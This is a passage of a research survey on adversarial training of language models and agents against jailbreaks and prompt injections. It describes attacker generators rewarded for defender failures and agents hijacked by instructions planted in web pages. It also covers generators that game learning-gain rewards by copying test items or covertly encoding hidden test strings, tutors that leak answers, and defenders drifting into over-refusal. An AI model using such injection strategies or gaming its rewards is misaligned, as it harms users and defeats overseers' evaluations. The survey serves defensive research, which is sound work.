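*DACE* still does best in every row, but its lead depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-4o, the difference on WildJailbreak almost disappears. The defender had evidently learned some responses that Qwen3Guard rates as safe but other judges don't. The tests of coverage and replay used only Qwen3Guard, so the benefits of both may also be smaller than they appear.

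Other tests give better evidence of a real improvement. Yu and colleagues ran five attack programs against the defenders, with GPT-4o as the judge. The strongest program succeeded on 54.7% of requests against MAGIC's defender and 42.8% against *DACE*'s. *DACE* did not increase over-refusal on this learner, and its attacker kept improving against unfamiliar models, reaching an average success rate of 68% after 300 steps. That attacker also made search programs more effective against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were not used in its training. With one of the programs, using it instead of an untrained attacker raised the success rate from 6.9% to 15.0% against Claude Opus 4.8 and from 10.0% to 20.9% against GPT-5.5.

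In the last 15 steps of training, the attacks that *DACE* generated covered 88% of the cells, while MAGIC's covered 46%. But *DACE*'s attacks were spread unevenly, with an entropy equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells, only slightly more than MAGIC's 29. The final archive was much more even, equivalent to about 74 cells, so much of the variety in the defender's training probably came from replaying old attacks rather than from the current generator.

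### Whether a progress reward is still needed

Combining a failure reward with a coverage reward and replay deals with narrowing and forgetting using modest extra computation. The coverage reward needs only a count over 120 cells, and replay increases the number of responses generated per round by about 25%, whereas measuring the learner's improvement from each set of examples would need many trial training runs. The combination also keeps the failure reward's main strength, because the attacker still receives a high reward for severe attacks that always work.

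Unlearnable examples remain a problem because the replay pool ranks attacks by whether they still work. If the system tests an attack once per round and the attack always succeeds, the count s approaches 10 and the estimated threat approaches 11/12, or 0.92. An ambiguous request from family C would settle at almost the same value as a severe attack from family D. Both would take up replay places round after round, although training can improve the defender only on D. The coverage reward doesn't distinguish them either, and it adds a bonus for ambiguous requests in any cell that is still sparse.

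Yu and colleagues had to handle a case of this kind by hand when they designed the grid. They took their risk categories from an existing list of 14 but left out sexual content, because the judge often marked harmless requests in that category as unsafe. They explain that coverage there would have measured noise instead of "a genuine learning target". A reward for improvement on separate, reliably labelled tests could in principle have revealed the problem without human intervention. Removing the category also meant that the coverage reward gave the attacker no reason to look for real failures in it.

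The replay pool already provides some of the information needed to measure progress, because it retests the same attacks as the defender changes. A falling threat estimate suggests that the defender is improving on an attack, while one that stays high through many replays suggests that it isn't. *DACE* uses only the current estimate. A developer could compare estimates over time and send attacks whose estimates stay high to human reviewers, who could decide whether they belong with C or D. This would still measure progress only on attacks the defender has trained on, and memorising a response to one attack may not help with others.

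None of these experiments compared a failure reward with a reward for learning progress on a chat model, so it's unclear whether coverage and replay make a progress reward unnecessary. SOAR's generators of mathematics problems kept most of their variety when rewarded for measured gain, even without a coverage term, but attackers might behave differently. A fair comparison should be between a progress reward and a failure reward with coverage and replay, which is a stronger alternative than a failure reward alone.

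### Failures outside the grid

The coverage reward depends on someone listing the relevant strategies in advance. Yu and colleagues point out that the attacker can write any text, so it could still find an attack that fits no cell, and the defender could train on it. They think such an attack would simply earn no coverage reward, but the format reward also penalises the attacker unless it declares one of the 120 cells. An attacker that discovered something from family E would therefore have to mislabel it or lose reward.

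An independent classifier agreed with about 95% of the attacker's declared cells, so deliberate mislabelling doesn't seem to be common. But the classifier used the same grid, so it could not have revealed a missing category. The grid also counts all attacks in a cell as the same kind, so even when every cell contains some attacks, an unknown number of different weaknesses may remain within each one. Adding cells would help, but the attacker would then produce fewer examples per cell, and Yu and colleagues have not tested a larger grid.

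Every cell in *DACE*'s grid describes a single message, so the grid leaves out attacks spread over several messages. Yu and colleagues tested the defenders against such attacks with a program that conducts whole conversations, trying ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of the requests against the original model, 85.4% against MAGIC's defender and 79.1% against *DACE*'s. Training on attacks from all 120 cells therefore gave limited protection against multi-message attacks.

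## Training tool-using agents against adaptive attacks

Attacks that unfold over several steps are a bigger problem for agents, which read web pages, emails and files as they work. Attackers can plant instructions, known as prompt injections, in that material. The agent can't ignore the material, because it also contains information the agent needs for the task.

A chatbot can usually handle a harmful request by refusing it, but an agent that stops work leaves its user's task unfinished. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate together with the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. The two outcomes are separate because an agent can make the purchase its user wanted and still leak a passcode to the attacker.

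Agent tasks are also long, and the reward usually comes only at the end. If the agent gets 1 for finishing the task safely and 0 otherwise, it gets the same reward for giving up as for obeying the attacker. With only this reward, a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail provides no training signal. This was true of 178 of 300 groups in an early update of the web agent from *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). Attackers have a similar problem, because most of their attempts against a capable agent fail.

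### Adapting both the tasks and the attacks

Hashmi and colleagues trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. One writes tasks, one plants injections, and one is the web agent. During training, a fixed model simulates the web by predicting the page that would follow each action, including pages that contain an injection. Another fixed model judges whether the agent completed its task.

In the first stage, the task writer and the agent take turns to train. The agent attempts each task several times, and if it succeeds on a share p of the attempts, the task writer earns

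curriculum reward = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

minus a penalty for tasks worded like others in the batch. This reward closely resembles the learnability score and has the same weaknesses.

The second stage freezes the task writer and trains the attacker and the agent in turn. The system records several runs without an attack, on tasks the agent completes at least half the time. It then replays each run up to a chosen step, inserts the injection and lets the agent continue. The attacker earns

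attacker reward = share of the successful runs that fail once the injection is added,

again minus a penalty for repetition. This is a failure reward that gives no credit for runs the agent would have failed anyway. It therefore resembles regret, with the agent's own performance without an attack in place of the best achievable result.

The correction excludes tasks that were impossible from the start, but an injection can also make a task impossible. For instance, the simulated page may lose a button the agent needs. Hashmi and colleagues don't check for this. The attacker would get the full reward for such an attack, and the agent would learn nothing. Some failures are also due to chance. In matched runs with and without an attacker, 29.1% went from success to failure under attack, but 5.5% went from failure to success.

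In the second stage, the agent trains on a mix of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and ordinary tasks. To find out what the first stage contributed, the team also ran the second stage without it. The table shows the percentage of 150 form-filling tasks that each agent completed in the simulator.

| Training | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 48.1 |
| Curriculum stage only | 79.3 | 54.3 |
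| Adversarial stage only | 76.7 | 57.0 |
| Both stages | 81.3 | 57.5 |

The curriculum stage on its own raised completion under attack by 6.3 points, although the agent had never seen an injection. But the adversarial stage made the agent almost as robust without it. Removing the curriculum stage from the full system lowered performance by 4.67 points without an attack but by only 0.44 points under attack, which is less than the variation between repeated tests. The experiment doesn't compare learning progress with failure as a reward for attacks, because the attacker had the same reward in both versions. Each version was also trained only once, and the two used different amounts of computation.

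Kimi-K3, a much larger model that had no part in training, was a harder opponent. Against its injections, the untrained agent completed 23.0% of tasks, rising to 29.7% after the first adversarial round and 30.7% by the end of training. The last two rounds added 3.8 points against the system's own attackers but only 1.0 against Kimi-K3, so the agent may have been learning mainly about those attackers.

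The team tested agents against attacks only in the simulator. In a real browser, it tested only the agents from the curriculum stage. The share of forms submitted correctly there rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, but in 36% of comparisons the best of these agents succeeded in the simulator and failed in the browser.

### When more successful attacks make worse training data

The repetition penalty in *AdvSim2Real* compares only the wording of attacks, not their strategies. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker rewarded for success can settle on a few strategies. Their attacker earned a reward when the agent carried out both the user's task and the injected one, and its successful attacks concentrated on two templates.

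The team trained an agent on these attacks together with a set of fixed ones, then tested it on five other families of fixed attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but two of the five families were templates the attacker had rediscovered. On one of the other three, the rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The agent also completed fewer tasks when not under attack, down from 61.9% to 49.5%.

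Their remedy, RETA, adds a reward for strategies that earlier attacks don't explain:

1. A language model describes how each attack redirects the agent.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector. A method called dictionary learning then finds a smaller set of basic vectors, so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each description. Each basic vector represents a recurring strategy.
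3. For a new attack, the system finds the basic strategies that best reconstruct its description. A judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the attack.
4. The system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, and the attacker earns 1 minus the result. A familiar strategy in new words therefore earns little.
5. Every 50 training steps, the system adds the successful attacks that it could not explain well and learns the dictionary again.

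This list of strategies grows during training, unlike the fixed grid in *DACE*. The attacker can therefore earn the bonus for a kind of attack that nobody listed in advance, although it still has to find a first example.

To test the bonus, He and colleagues trained a new agent on the attacks from each 50-step phase and measured its resistance to an unseen family of attacks. The attack success rate fell from 50% for the first phase's agent to 20% for the last with the bonus, and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The trends favour the bonus, but the final difference is small, and the first-phase attacks produced without the bonus were as useful for training as the last-phase attacks produced with it. RETA uses this procedure, which measures how useful the attacks are for training, only as a check, not as a reward.

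The RETA agent also learned to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. After training, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on average, compared with 32.1% for the untrained agent and 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on fixed attacks. However, RETA completed only 55.8% of user tasks under these attacks, while Meta-SecAlign completed 69.2%.

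*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often produces better training data. It compared two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, with a new one, PIPETTE-Red, which earns the dictionary bonus only when its attack succeeds. All three attacked agents on the same 560 training tasks. The team then trained new agents on each attacker's successful attacks, some with reinforcement learning and others to imitate what the original agent did without the injection.

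The first two rows of the table show how many training tasks each attacker compromised at least once. The other rows show the highest success rate among three unseen attacks against the trained agent.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks compromised, Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Training tasks compromised, Llama-8B | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
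| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith compromised more tasks than RL-Hammer on both models but produced the less robust agent in three of the four comparisons. The test had only 40 cases, so two of those three differences amount to one or two cases each. Only the 20-point difference for Qwen3-4B is substantial.

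PIPETTE-Red compromised the most tasks and also produced the most robust agents, so attacks with a high success rate can still be good training data. However, success rate doesn't reliably predict how much agents will learn from them. The attackers also collected different numbers of attacks, so PIPETTE-Red's advantage may not come entirely from variety.

Imitation produced more robust agents than reinforcement learning in all six comparisons, but it made some of them much less useful. Llama-8B's completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 40.2% to 15.5% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and to 29.9% after imitation training on PIPETTE-Red's.

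*PIPETTE* reduces this drawback by giving feedback on each token the agent writes. It compares the token's probability when a note tells the agent to ignore the injection with its probability when the note tells the agent to obey. Training favours tokens that are more likely with the first note. Feedback on individual steps, not just the final outcome, helps with long tasks. Combined with training in the same kind of reasoning as RETA, *PIPETTE* raised Llama-8B's completion rate to 41.2%, slightly above the original model's.

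### Training against earlier opponents

An agent that adapts to the latest attacks may become vulnerable to older ones, as chat models do when trained without replay. *AdvSim2Real* guards against this by storing earlier attacks. ARLAS, a 2025 system described by Hashmi and colleagues, instead stores every earlier version of the attacker and trains the agent against all of them in a zero-sum game. Running a stored attacker takes more compute than reusing a stored attack, but the attacker can write new injections to suit the current task.

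In ARLAS, only the agent trains against earlier opponents. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to both sides, so the attacker also trains against earlier agents with different weaknesses. The attacker can plant several injections during one task and revise each one based on the agent's response to the previous one. It first learns from successful attacks by stronger models, because it would rarely earn a reward otherwise.

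The attacker then earns 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed attack in the correct format. The agent earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it without obeying the attacker, and −1 for obeying. Abandoning the task is therefore better than obeying the attacker but much worse than completing the task safely.

The table shows results on 1,187 test cases with an attacker that adapted during each task, averaged over three rounds of testing.

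| Training of the agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against the current attacker, without stored opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Against current and earlier attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against earlier opponents helped a little. In a separate comparison with one run per version, the agent safely completed 51.7% of tasks when neither side trained against earlier opponents and 54.1% when both did. When only the agent did, as in ARLAS, it safely completed 52.2%, which is too close to 51.7% to show a benefit.

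The demonstrations made a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues used the stored attackers to challenge two stronger models and kept only runs in which the stronger model completed the task and resisted any attack, including runs with no injection. Fine-tuning the agent on 5,760 of these runs reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 0.2%. This fits the theoretical result that supervised training can teach a response the learner rarely finds by itself. The attackers trained on failures in *CoER* were therefore also useful for creating difficult situations in which a better model could demonstrate what to do. However, the test attacker's weights were fixed, so it could not train against the finished agent.

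### The cost of finding strong attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecPO* that training an attacker alongside the agent is almost infeasible outside the leading companies. *AdvSim2Real* and *CoER* show that university researchers can do it with models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, but it still takes a lot of computation. One round of the curriculum stage in *AdvSim2Real* took two GPUs nearly 21 hours.

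*SecPO* searches for attacks instead of training an attacker. For each training example, an existing model proposes eight injections, and a judge scores how far each one diverts the current agent. The scores guide the next eight proposals. After 30 rounds, the agent trains on the strongest of the 240 attempts. Across 19,157 examples, the search makes about 4.6 million attempts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 processors and also required many calls to commercial models.

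The search selects attacks only for failure, but the design reduces two of the usual problems. Each search starts from a different user request and a different injected instruction, which limits how much the range of attacks narrows, much as starting from different images does for image attacks. Each example also includes a correct response, which the original model gave without the injection, so the agent can learn even from attacks it never resists.

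The training method also changes how the agent preserves its existing abilities. Meta-SecAlign kept the agent close to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which was insecure. *SecPO* instead aims for

agent's behaviour on the attacked input = original model's behaviour on the clean input.

Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks they found against the 8-billion-parameter model to train one with 27 billion parameters. The training took only 56 processor-hours. Three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against the larger model 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign. One of the three used an attacker trained specifically against each finished model. The larger model's average score on tests of general ability did not fall. Strong, varied attacks found against one model can therefore be useful for training another.

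The change in training method accounts for part of the improvement. In tests that separated the two changes, training on the stronger attacks cut attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the type of attack tested. The new method cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

### OpenAI's deployed models

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its attacker rewarded for model failure, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In early experiments with one defending model, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they trained it against many models with different strengths. In a test with nine defending models, attacks found against one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

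In a controlled experiment on a smaller model, a defender became more robust to unseen attacks when it was trained against an attacker that learned alongside it than when the attacker was untrained. This held even when the untrained attacker could test and revise its attacks. The result supports training the attacker, but the experiment did not compare different rewards for the attacker.

The attackers also found examples like those in the ambiguous family C. In some tasks, they made harmless requests for which a reasonable answer would break the literal wording of a rule, so the automatic grader recorded a failure. Wallace and colleagues call this a common trick. GPT-Red therefore still needs clear rules and reliable grading, even though it checks that attacks are valid.

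After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts against it in scenarios from a 2025 attack competition, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests using other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including all agentic coding tasks. Resistance to one difficult class of attack rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

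These tests show a large improvement in a deployed model, but not how much of it came from GPT-Red. They compare GPT-5.6 with older models, which differ from it in many other ways. Models since GPT-5.2 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.6 with an otherwise identical model trained without these attacks. Testing the choice of reward would require another version, trained on attacks from a generator rewarded for the model's improvement.

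GPT-Red also supplied many of the test attacks, so a kind of failure it never finds could be missing from both training and testing. Human-written attacks provide a partial check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of those from the 2025 competition, but they were written to defeat older models.

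## Measuring learning gain in safety training

As of December 2026, no published safety study appears to have rewarded an attack-writing language model for how much its attacks improve the model that trains on them. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red "the largest published safety RL run to date", but they rewarded it for causing failures and measured the defender's improvement only afterwards. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) does not test whether its attacker's successful attacks help train a defender, and leaves that to future work.

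### The nearest experiments

The closest test comes from image classification. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to choose the settings of an attack on each image, such as how far the pixels may change and how many steps the attack takes. One part of the network's reward is the classifier's loss on the attacked image, which rewards failure. The other two parts measure how well the classifier does on the same image after one training step on the attacked version, once under a different attack and once unaltered. Neither part subtracts the score before the update, but that score doesn't depend on the chosen settings, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking of the settings.

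The table shows the trained classifiers' accuracy in percent. AutoAttack is a combination of four strong attacks.

| Reward for choosing attack settings | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 81.8 | 49.1 |
| Failure, and robustness after the update | 81.5 | 49.3 |
| Failure, and accuracy on unaltered images after the update | 81.9 | 49.2 |
| All three | 82.3 | 49.9 |

The full reward scored 0.8 points higher under AutoAttack than the failure reward alone. Jia and colleagues give one figure per version, so differences this small could be due to chance. They also never removed the failure reward, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward for improvement would do alone. Their generator only picks settings from a fixed range, so it can't drift towards ambiguous requests as a generator that writes text can. Training took only modestly longer than ordinary adversarial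 training, at 365 minutes compared with 261, because each trial update was a single step.

Research on language-model safety has selected training data by how much it improves the model. In bilevel optimisation, an inner process trains the model and an outer process adjusts the training data to improve the model's performance on trusted validation examples. *SEAL* (2024) applied this to safety fine-tuning. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, point out that such selection discards a harmful question together with its bad answer, although the question may be worth keeping. Their method has the current model write new answers and gives more weight to those that fit the validation data, but it does not generate new attacks.

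*MAGIC* (2026) also describes its attacker and defender as playing a two-level game, in which the attacker anticipates the defender's reaction. However, that reaction is the defender's answer to the attack, not what the defender learns from it. Kazoom and colleagues do reward a language model's improvement, but they give the reward to a selector, not the generator, and their task is unrelated to safety.

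### Computing the reward

A developer could adapt the measured gain that SOAR uses for mathematics problems:

1. Save the defender, including the state of its training algorithm, and make two copies.
2. Train one copy for a few steps on a batch of the generator's attacks, with proper responses or a judge to score the copy's own.
3. Train the other copy for the same number of steps on a control batch, such as attacks from the untrained generator.
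4. Test both copies on held-out attacks and held-out harmless requests.
5. Weight each successful attack by its severity.
6. Reward the generator for the difference between the two copies' scores, then discard both copies and restore the saved defender.

A gate can then decide which batches the real defender trains on. The score of each copy is

score = −(severity-weighted attack success rate) − λ × (refusal rate on harmless requests),

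where λ sets the cost of a needless refusal. The control matters because extra training of any kind may make a defender more cautious, and the generator shouldn't get credit for that. If several batches share one control, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, but it does show which of them beat ordinary data.

Without the harmless requests, a batch that taught the defender to refuse everything would earn the highest possible reward. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time and the defender refuses 5% of harmless requests. Refusing everything lowers the attack success rate by 20 points and raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 95. With λ = 1 the score falls by 75 points, but with λ = 0.2 it still rises by one. λ must be above 0.21 for the score to fall, or above 0.63 if attacks start with a 60% success rate. Harmless requests matter even more here than in ordinary adversarial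 training, because rewarding the generator for improvement would train it to produce batches that lead to what Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "degenerate refuse-everything strategy".

An average safety score can hide losses in individual categories of harm. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) found that self-play training made one defender safer in most categories, but on one collection of requests, attack success on drug-related requests rose from 6% to 18%. A developer could withhold the reward for a batch of generated data if training on it worsens any category by more than a set amount.

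The held-out attacks also need to be strong. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested one adversarially trained model with both a small and a large search for attacks, and the benefit of training looked much larger with the small search. A generator rewarded on weak attacks could therefore earn a high reward for protection that a more persistent attacker would defeat.

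### The number of test prompts

Small improvements are hard to detect. If 20% of attacks succeed, the result on each prompt has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For two independent tests of n prompts each, one before training and one after,

standard error of the change = √(2 × 0.16 / n).

For a one-point change to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 0.005, which requires n = 0.32 / 0.005² = 12,800 prompts in each test. Even then, if the true improvement is one point, the measured change would reach two standard errors only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 26,000 prompts per test. The same formula applies when comparing a trained copy with a control copy.

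With four candidate batches per step and 200 steps, testing each batch on 12,800 prompts would require about 10 million judged responses, not counting controls or harmless requests. Smaller tests would give noisier rewards, but a generator can still learn from them because chance errors tend to cancel over many batches. With 1,280 prompts per test, the measured change would have the right sign about 74% of the time, and the generator would need more batches to learn.

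Using the same prompts in both tests can reduce the noise considerably. Suppose training fixes 2% of the prompts and breaks 1%. The improvement is still one point, but only 3% of the prompts contribute to the variance, and about 1,200 prompts are enough. The benefit is smaller when the defender is inconsistent. If every prompt had the same 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 32% would change result by chance, and pairing would not reduce the number of prompts needed. Sampling several answers to each prompt, or making the defender always give its most likely answer, reduces these chance changes. However, using only the most likely answer can hide occasional failures.

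Larger training batches produce larger changes, which take fewer test prompts to measure. The required number falls with the square of the change, so a five-point improvement needs only 512 prompts in each independent test. But with larger batches, more examples share one reward. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR, each step produced only two to four different reward values for 256 candidate problems. Adding test prompts can't remove the variation between training runs, so the developer still has to average over several trained copies.

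Rare failures need their own tests. If the severe family D from the invented example makes up 1% of 12,800 prompts, a two-percentage-point improvement on it changes the result on only two or three prompts. Giving family D a higher weight magnifies the noise along with the improvement.

### Estimates without trial training

Gradient alignment is the simplest substitute for a trial run. Let g be the gradient of the learner's loss on an example, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on a reference set of target problems. Training moves the parameters against g. For a small step of size η,

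fall in reference loss ≈ η × (g · g_ref).

The dot product is positive when training on the example moves the learner in a direction that also helps on the reference set. *CompassPlay* instead uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as the reward, so an example can't score highly just because its gradient is large.

*CompassPlay* used 32 mathematics problems as the reference set for coding self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model. Over three runs, its reward beat the truncated failure reward from *Absolute Zero* by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests. The mathematics result is uncertain because scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs. *CompassPlay* also reached higher final accuracy than the reimplemented SOAR, using 95 GPU-hours instead of 109. But SOAR had only one run of 20 steps, so this comparison is better evidence about compute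 use than about which reward works best.

Influence functions estimate how the trained model would change if one training example had more weight. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park et al., 2026) calculates this effect by working backwards through the actual training steps. The method gives every example a weight of 1, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the final test result, and uses these values as rewards. Each example therefore gets its own reward, although the whole batch shares one training run.

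In one experiment, their generator paraphrased English Wikipedia articles, and its reward depended on how well a model trained on the paraphrases predicted text in another language. The generator learned to write in that language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. This worked only when the calculation included Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter. With plain gradient descent, where the one-step calculation reduces to the dot product above, the generator didn't reliably learn the language. Giving a single reward to the whole dataset also failed.

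Other studies support accounting for the training algorithm. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses an influence score compatible with Adam and reports a strong correlation between average influence and held-out accuracy. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also found it important to account for the training algorithm. Its method needs no reference set, because it rewards examples that push the learner in the direction its parameters have recently moved. This could be dangerous in safety training, because if a defender were drifting towards over-refusal, the method would reward examples that push it further in that direction.

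The calculation can also run in reverse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a copy of the model on the reference set and rewards the generated text on which the copy's loss falls most. One training run is enough to score every candidate, as in Mindermann and colleagues' method for avoiding mislabelled images. *Ask to Distill* (2026) scores a question without any training, using the guidance a teacher model gives on the student's answer. This measures how much guidance is available, but not whether the student will learn from it.

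*Socratic-SWE* (2026), which generates software-repair tasks, gives a reason to prefer alignment over difficulty: many tasks are hard "for irrelevant reasons", such as requiring specialised knowledge that isn't needed for the target tests. Ambiguous attacks should likewise have an average alignment close to zero, because their inconsistent labels push the defender in directions that cancel out.

These estimates have their own weaknesses in safety training. A lower loss on model refusals doesn't guarantee that fewer attacks succeed, and a reference set containing only refusals would reward over-refusal. *CompassPlay* also gives no alignment reward to tasks that the learner always fails, which would exclude family D. Gradient alignment doesn't require this restriction, because a developer who supplies the right response can compute a gradient even when the defender never produces it.

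Another approach is to learn to predict progress. In MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues add a small network to a language model and train both to predict, from the text of a goal, whether the agent will achieve it. They estimate progress as the difference between the current prediction and that of an older saved version. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also updates the estimates for related goals. The agent therefore doesn't have to stop and test every goal, and nobody has to group the goals by hand.

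In a text-based game designed for the study, MAGELLAN let the agent master every goal, while earlier methods failed unless an expert had grouped the goals for them. A similar predictor could estimate a defender's progress on different kinds of attack, but it wouldn't show which examples caused the progress. A generator trained on its predictions could also learn to produce attacks whose value the predictor overestimates. The experiment didn't test this second problem, because MAGELLAN's agent chose from existing goals.

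### Earning the reward without useful learning

A generator rewarded for learning gain can raise its reward by copying the problem used to measure that gain. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* generated new theorems from ones the learner had already proved. It used the original theorem's proof as the reference for each new theorem, and the generator could see the original theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, compared with under 1% from iteration 40 onwards for a generator rewarded for difficulty. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. With that change, the method matched the difficulty reward's final number of proved theorems using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

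A generator may learn what the tests contain even when they are hidden from it. Thrush and colleagues rewarded a generator for making another model better at predicting one random 32-character string. The string never appeared in the generator's prompt, but the generator learned to write it from the rewards alone. When the whole dataset received one score, the generator made no progress on the string, so a generator learns less about the tests from a coarser reward. In another experiment, training a model on paraphrases that still looked normal to readers produced a small image in the model's weights. People who read the generated examples might therefore not see why they were rewarded.

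A developer can reject near-copies of test prompts, replace some of the prompts regularly, and keep a final test that never affects any reward. The held-out attacks should also come from several sources. If the same generator wrote the training and test attacks, the defender could improve by recognising that generator's style. Ziegler suspected that the injury classifier had learned to recognise its contractors' style in this way.

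A generator may also damage a skill to earn a reward for restoring it. Suppose the attack success rate rises from 20% to 30% and then returns to 20%. A reward for absolute change gives 10 points twice, and one that ignores losses of skill gives 10 points once. Lewandowski and colleagues use the signed change, so the loss and the gain cancel.

Losses for damage cancel rewards for repair only if the tests stay the same throughout. If the tests omit a skill while the generator damages it but include it when the generator repairs it, the generator is rewarded for the repair without having lost any reward for the damage. Replacing test prompts to prevent overfitting can create this loophole, so some tests should stay fixed. Restoring the saved defender after each trial also limits the problem, because damage then lasts only if the harmful batch passes the gate.

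### Learning that lasts without the teacher

Two studies from 2026 each train one language model to tutor another and examine whether a reward for improvement produces good teaching. The student model's parameters never change, so whatever it "learns" exists only in the conversation. If the experimenters test the student on the same problem with the whole conversation available, the tutor can earn the reward by stating the answer.

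*The Assistance Dilemma* sets three conditions for preventing this. The student must solve a new variant of the problem. It must do so with the tutor's messages hidden, using only what it wrote itself. The tutor must also get a fixed penalty if it makes a factual error or hands over the solution. The table shows the results of removing each condition while training a 4-billion-parameter tutor. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, and a scoring model compared the tutor's replies with those of human teachers.

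| Training | Gain on the new variant | Solution handed over | Replies rated above a human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No penalty for errors or handing over | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Reward based on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's messages visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The first two figures in the last row are unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations hit a length limit. Even so, the measured gain was nearly the same for a tutor that gave away the solution in 31% of conversations and one that did so in 61%. Hiding the tutor's messages removed the benefit of giving away the solution but didn't penalize it. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

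*SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the tutor for the student's accuracy on a problem with the conversation minus its accuracy on the same problem without it. One gate stops messages that reveal the final answer from reaching the student, and another blocks explanations that don't suit the simulated student's preferred way of learning. Training raised the students' average accuracy after tutoring from 48.6% to 69.0%, and human teachers preferred the trained tutor's replies in 79.6% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the improvement depends on keeping the conversation, because the student model itself hasn't changed.

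The studies tested penalties in different setups, which may explain why they seem to disagree. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, a solution could still reach the student, so the penalty was needed to discourage revealing it. In *SHERPA*, gates already kept blocked messages from helping the student. Adding penalties for those messages lowered the score on a separate teaching test from 79.2% to 70.6%, or to 66.0% with larger penalties, but the added penalties also punished the tutor for misjudging a student's preferences. A safety developer could likewise block batches that contain test answers without penalising every unsuccessful attempt to find a useful attack.

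Training a copy of the defender has an advantage over both tutoring designs, because the improvement is in the copy's parameters. The developer can therefore test the copy with new attacks on the same weakness, without the generator's text, hints or extra safety instructions. If the improvement disappears under those conditions, it wouldn't protect the deployed model.

A test right after a few training steps can miss benefits that appear later. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the largest tutor stopped assigning independent work entirely because its reward covered only one problem, while independent work helps students over many problems. Similarly, a generator rewarded after each short trial would get no reward for attacks that help the defender only after further training.
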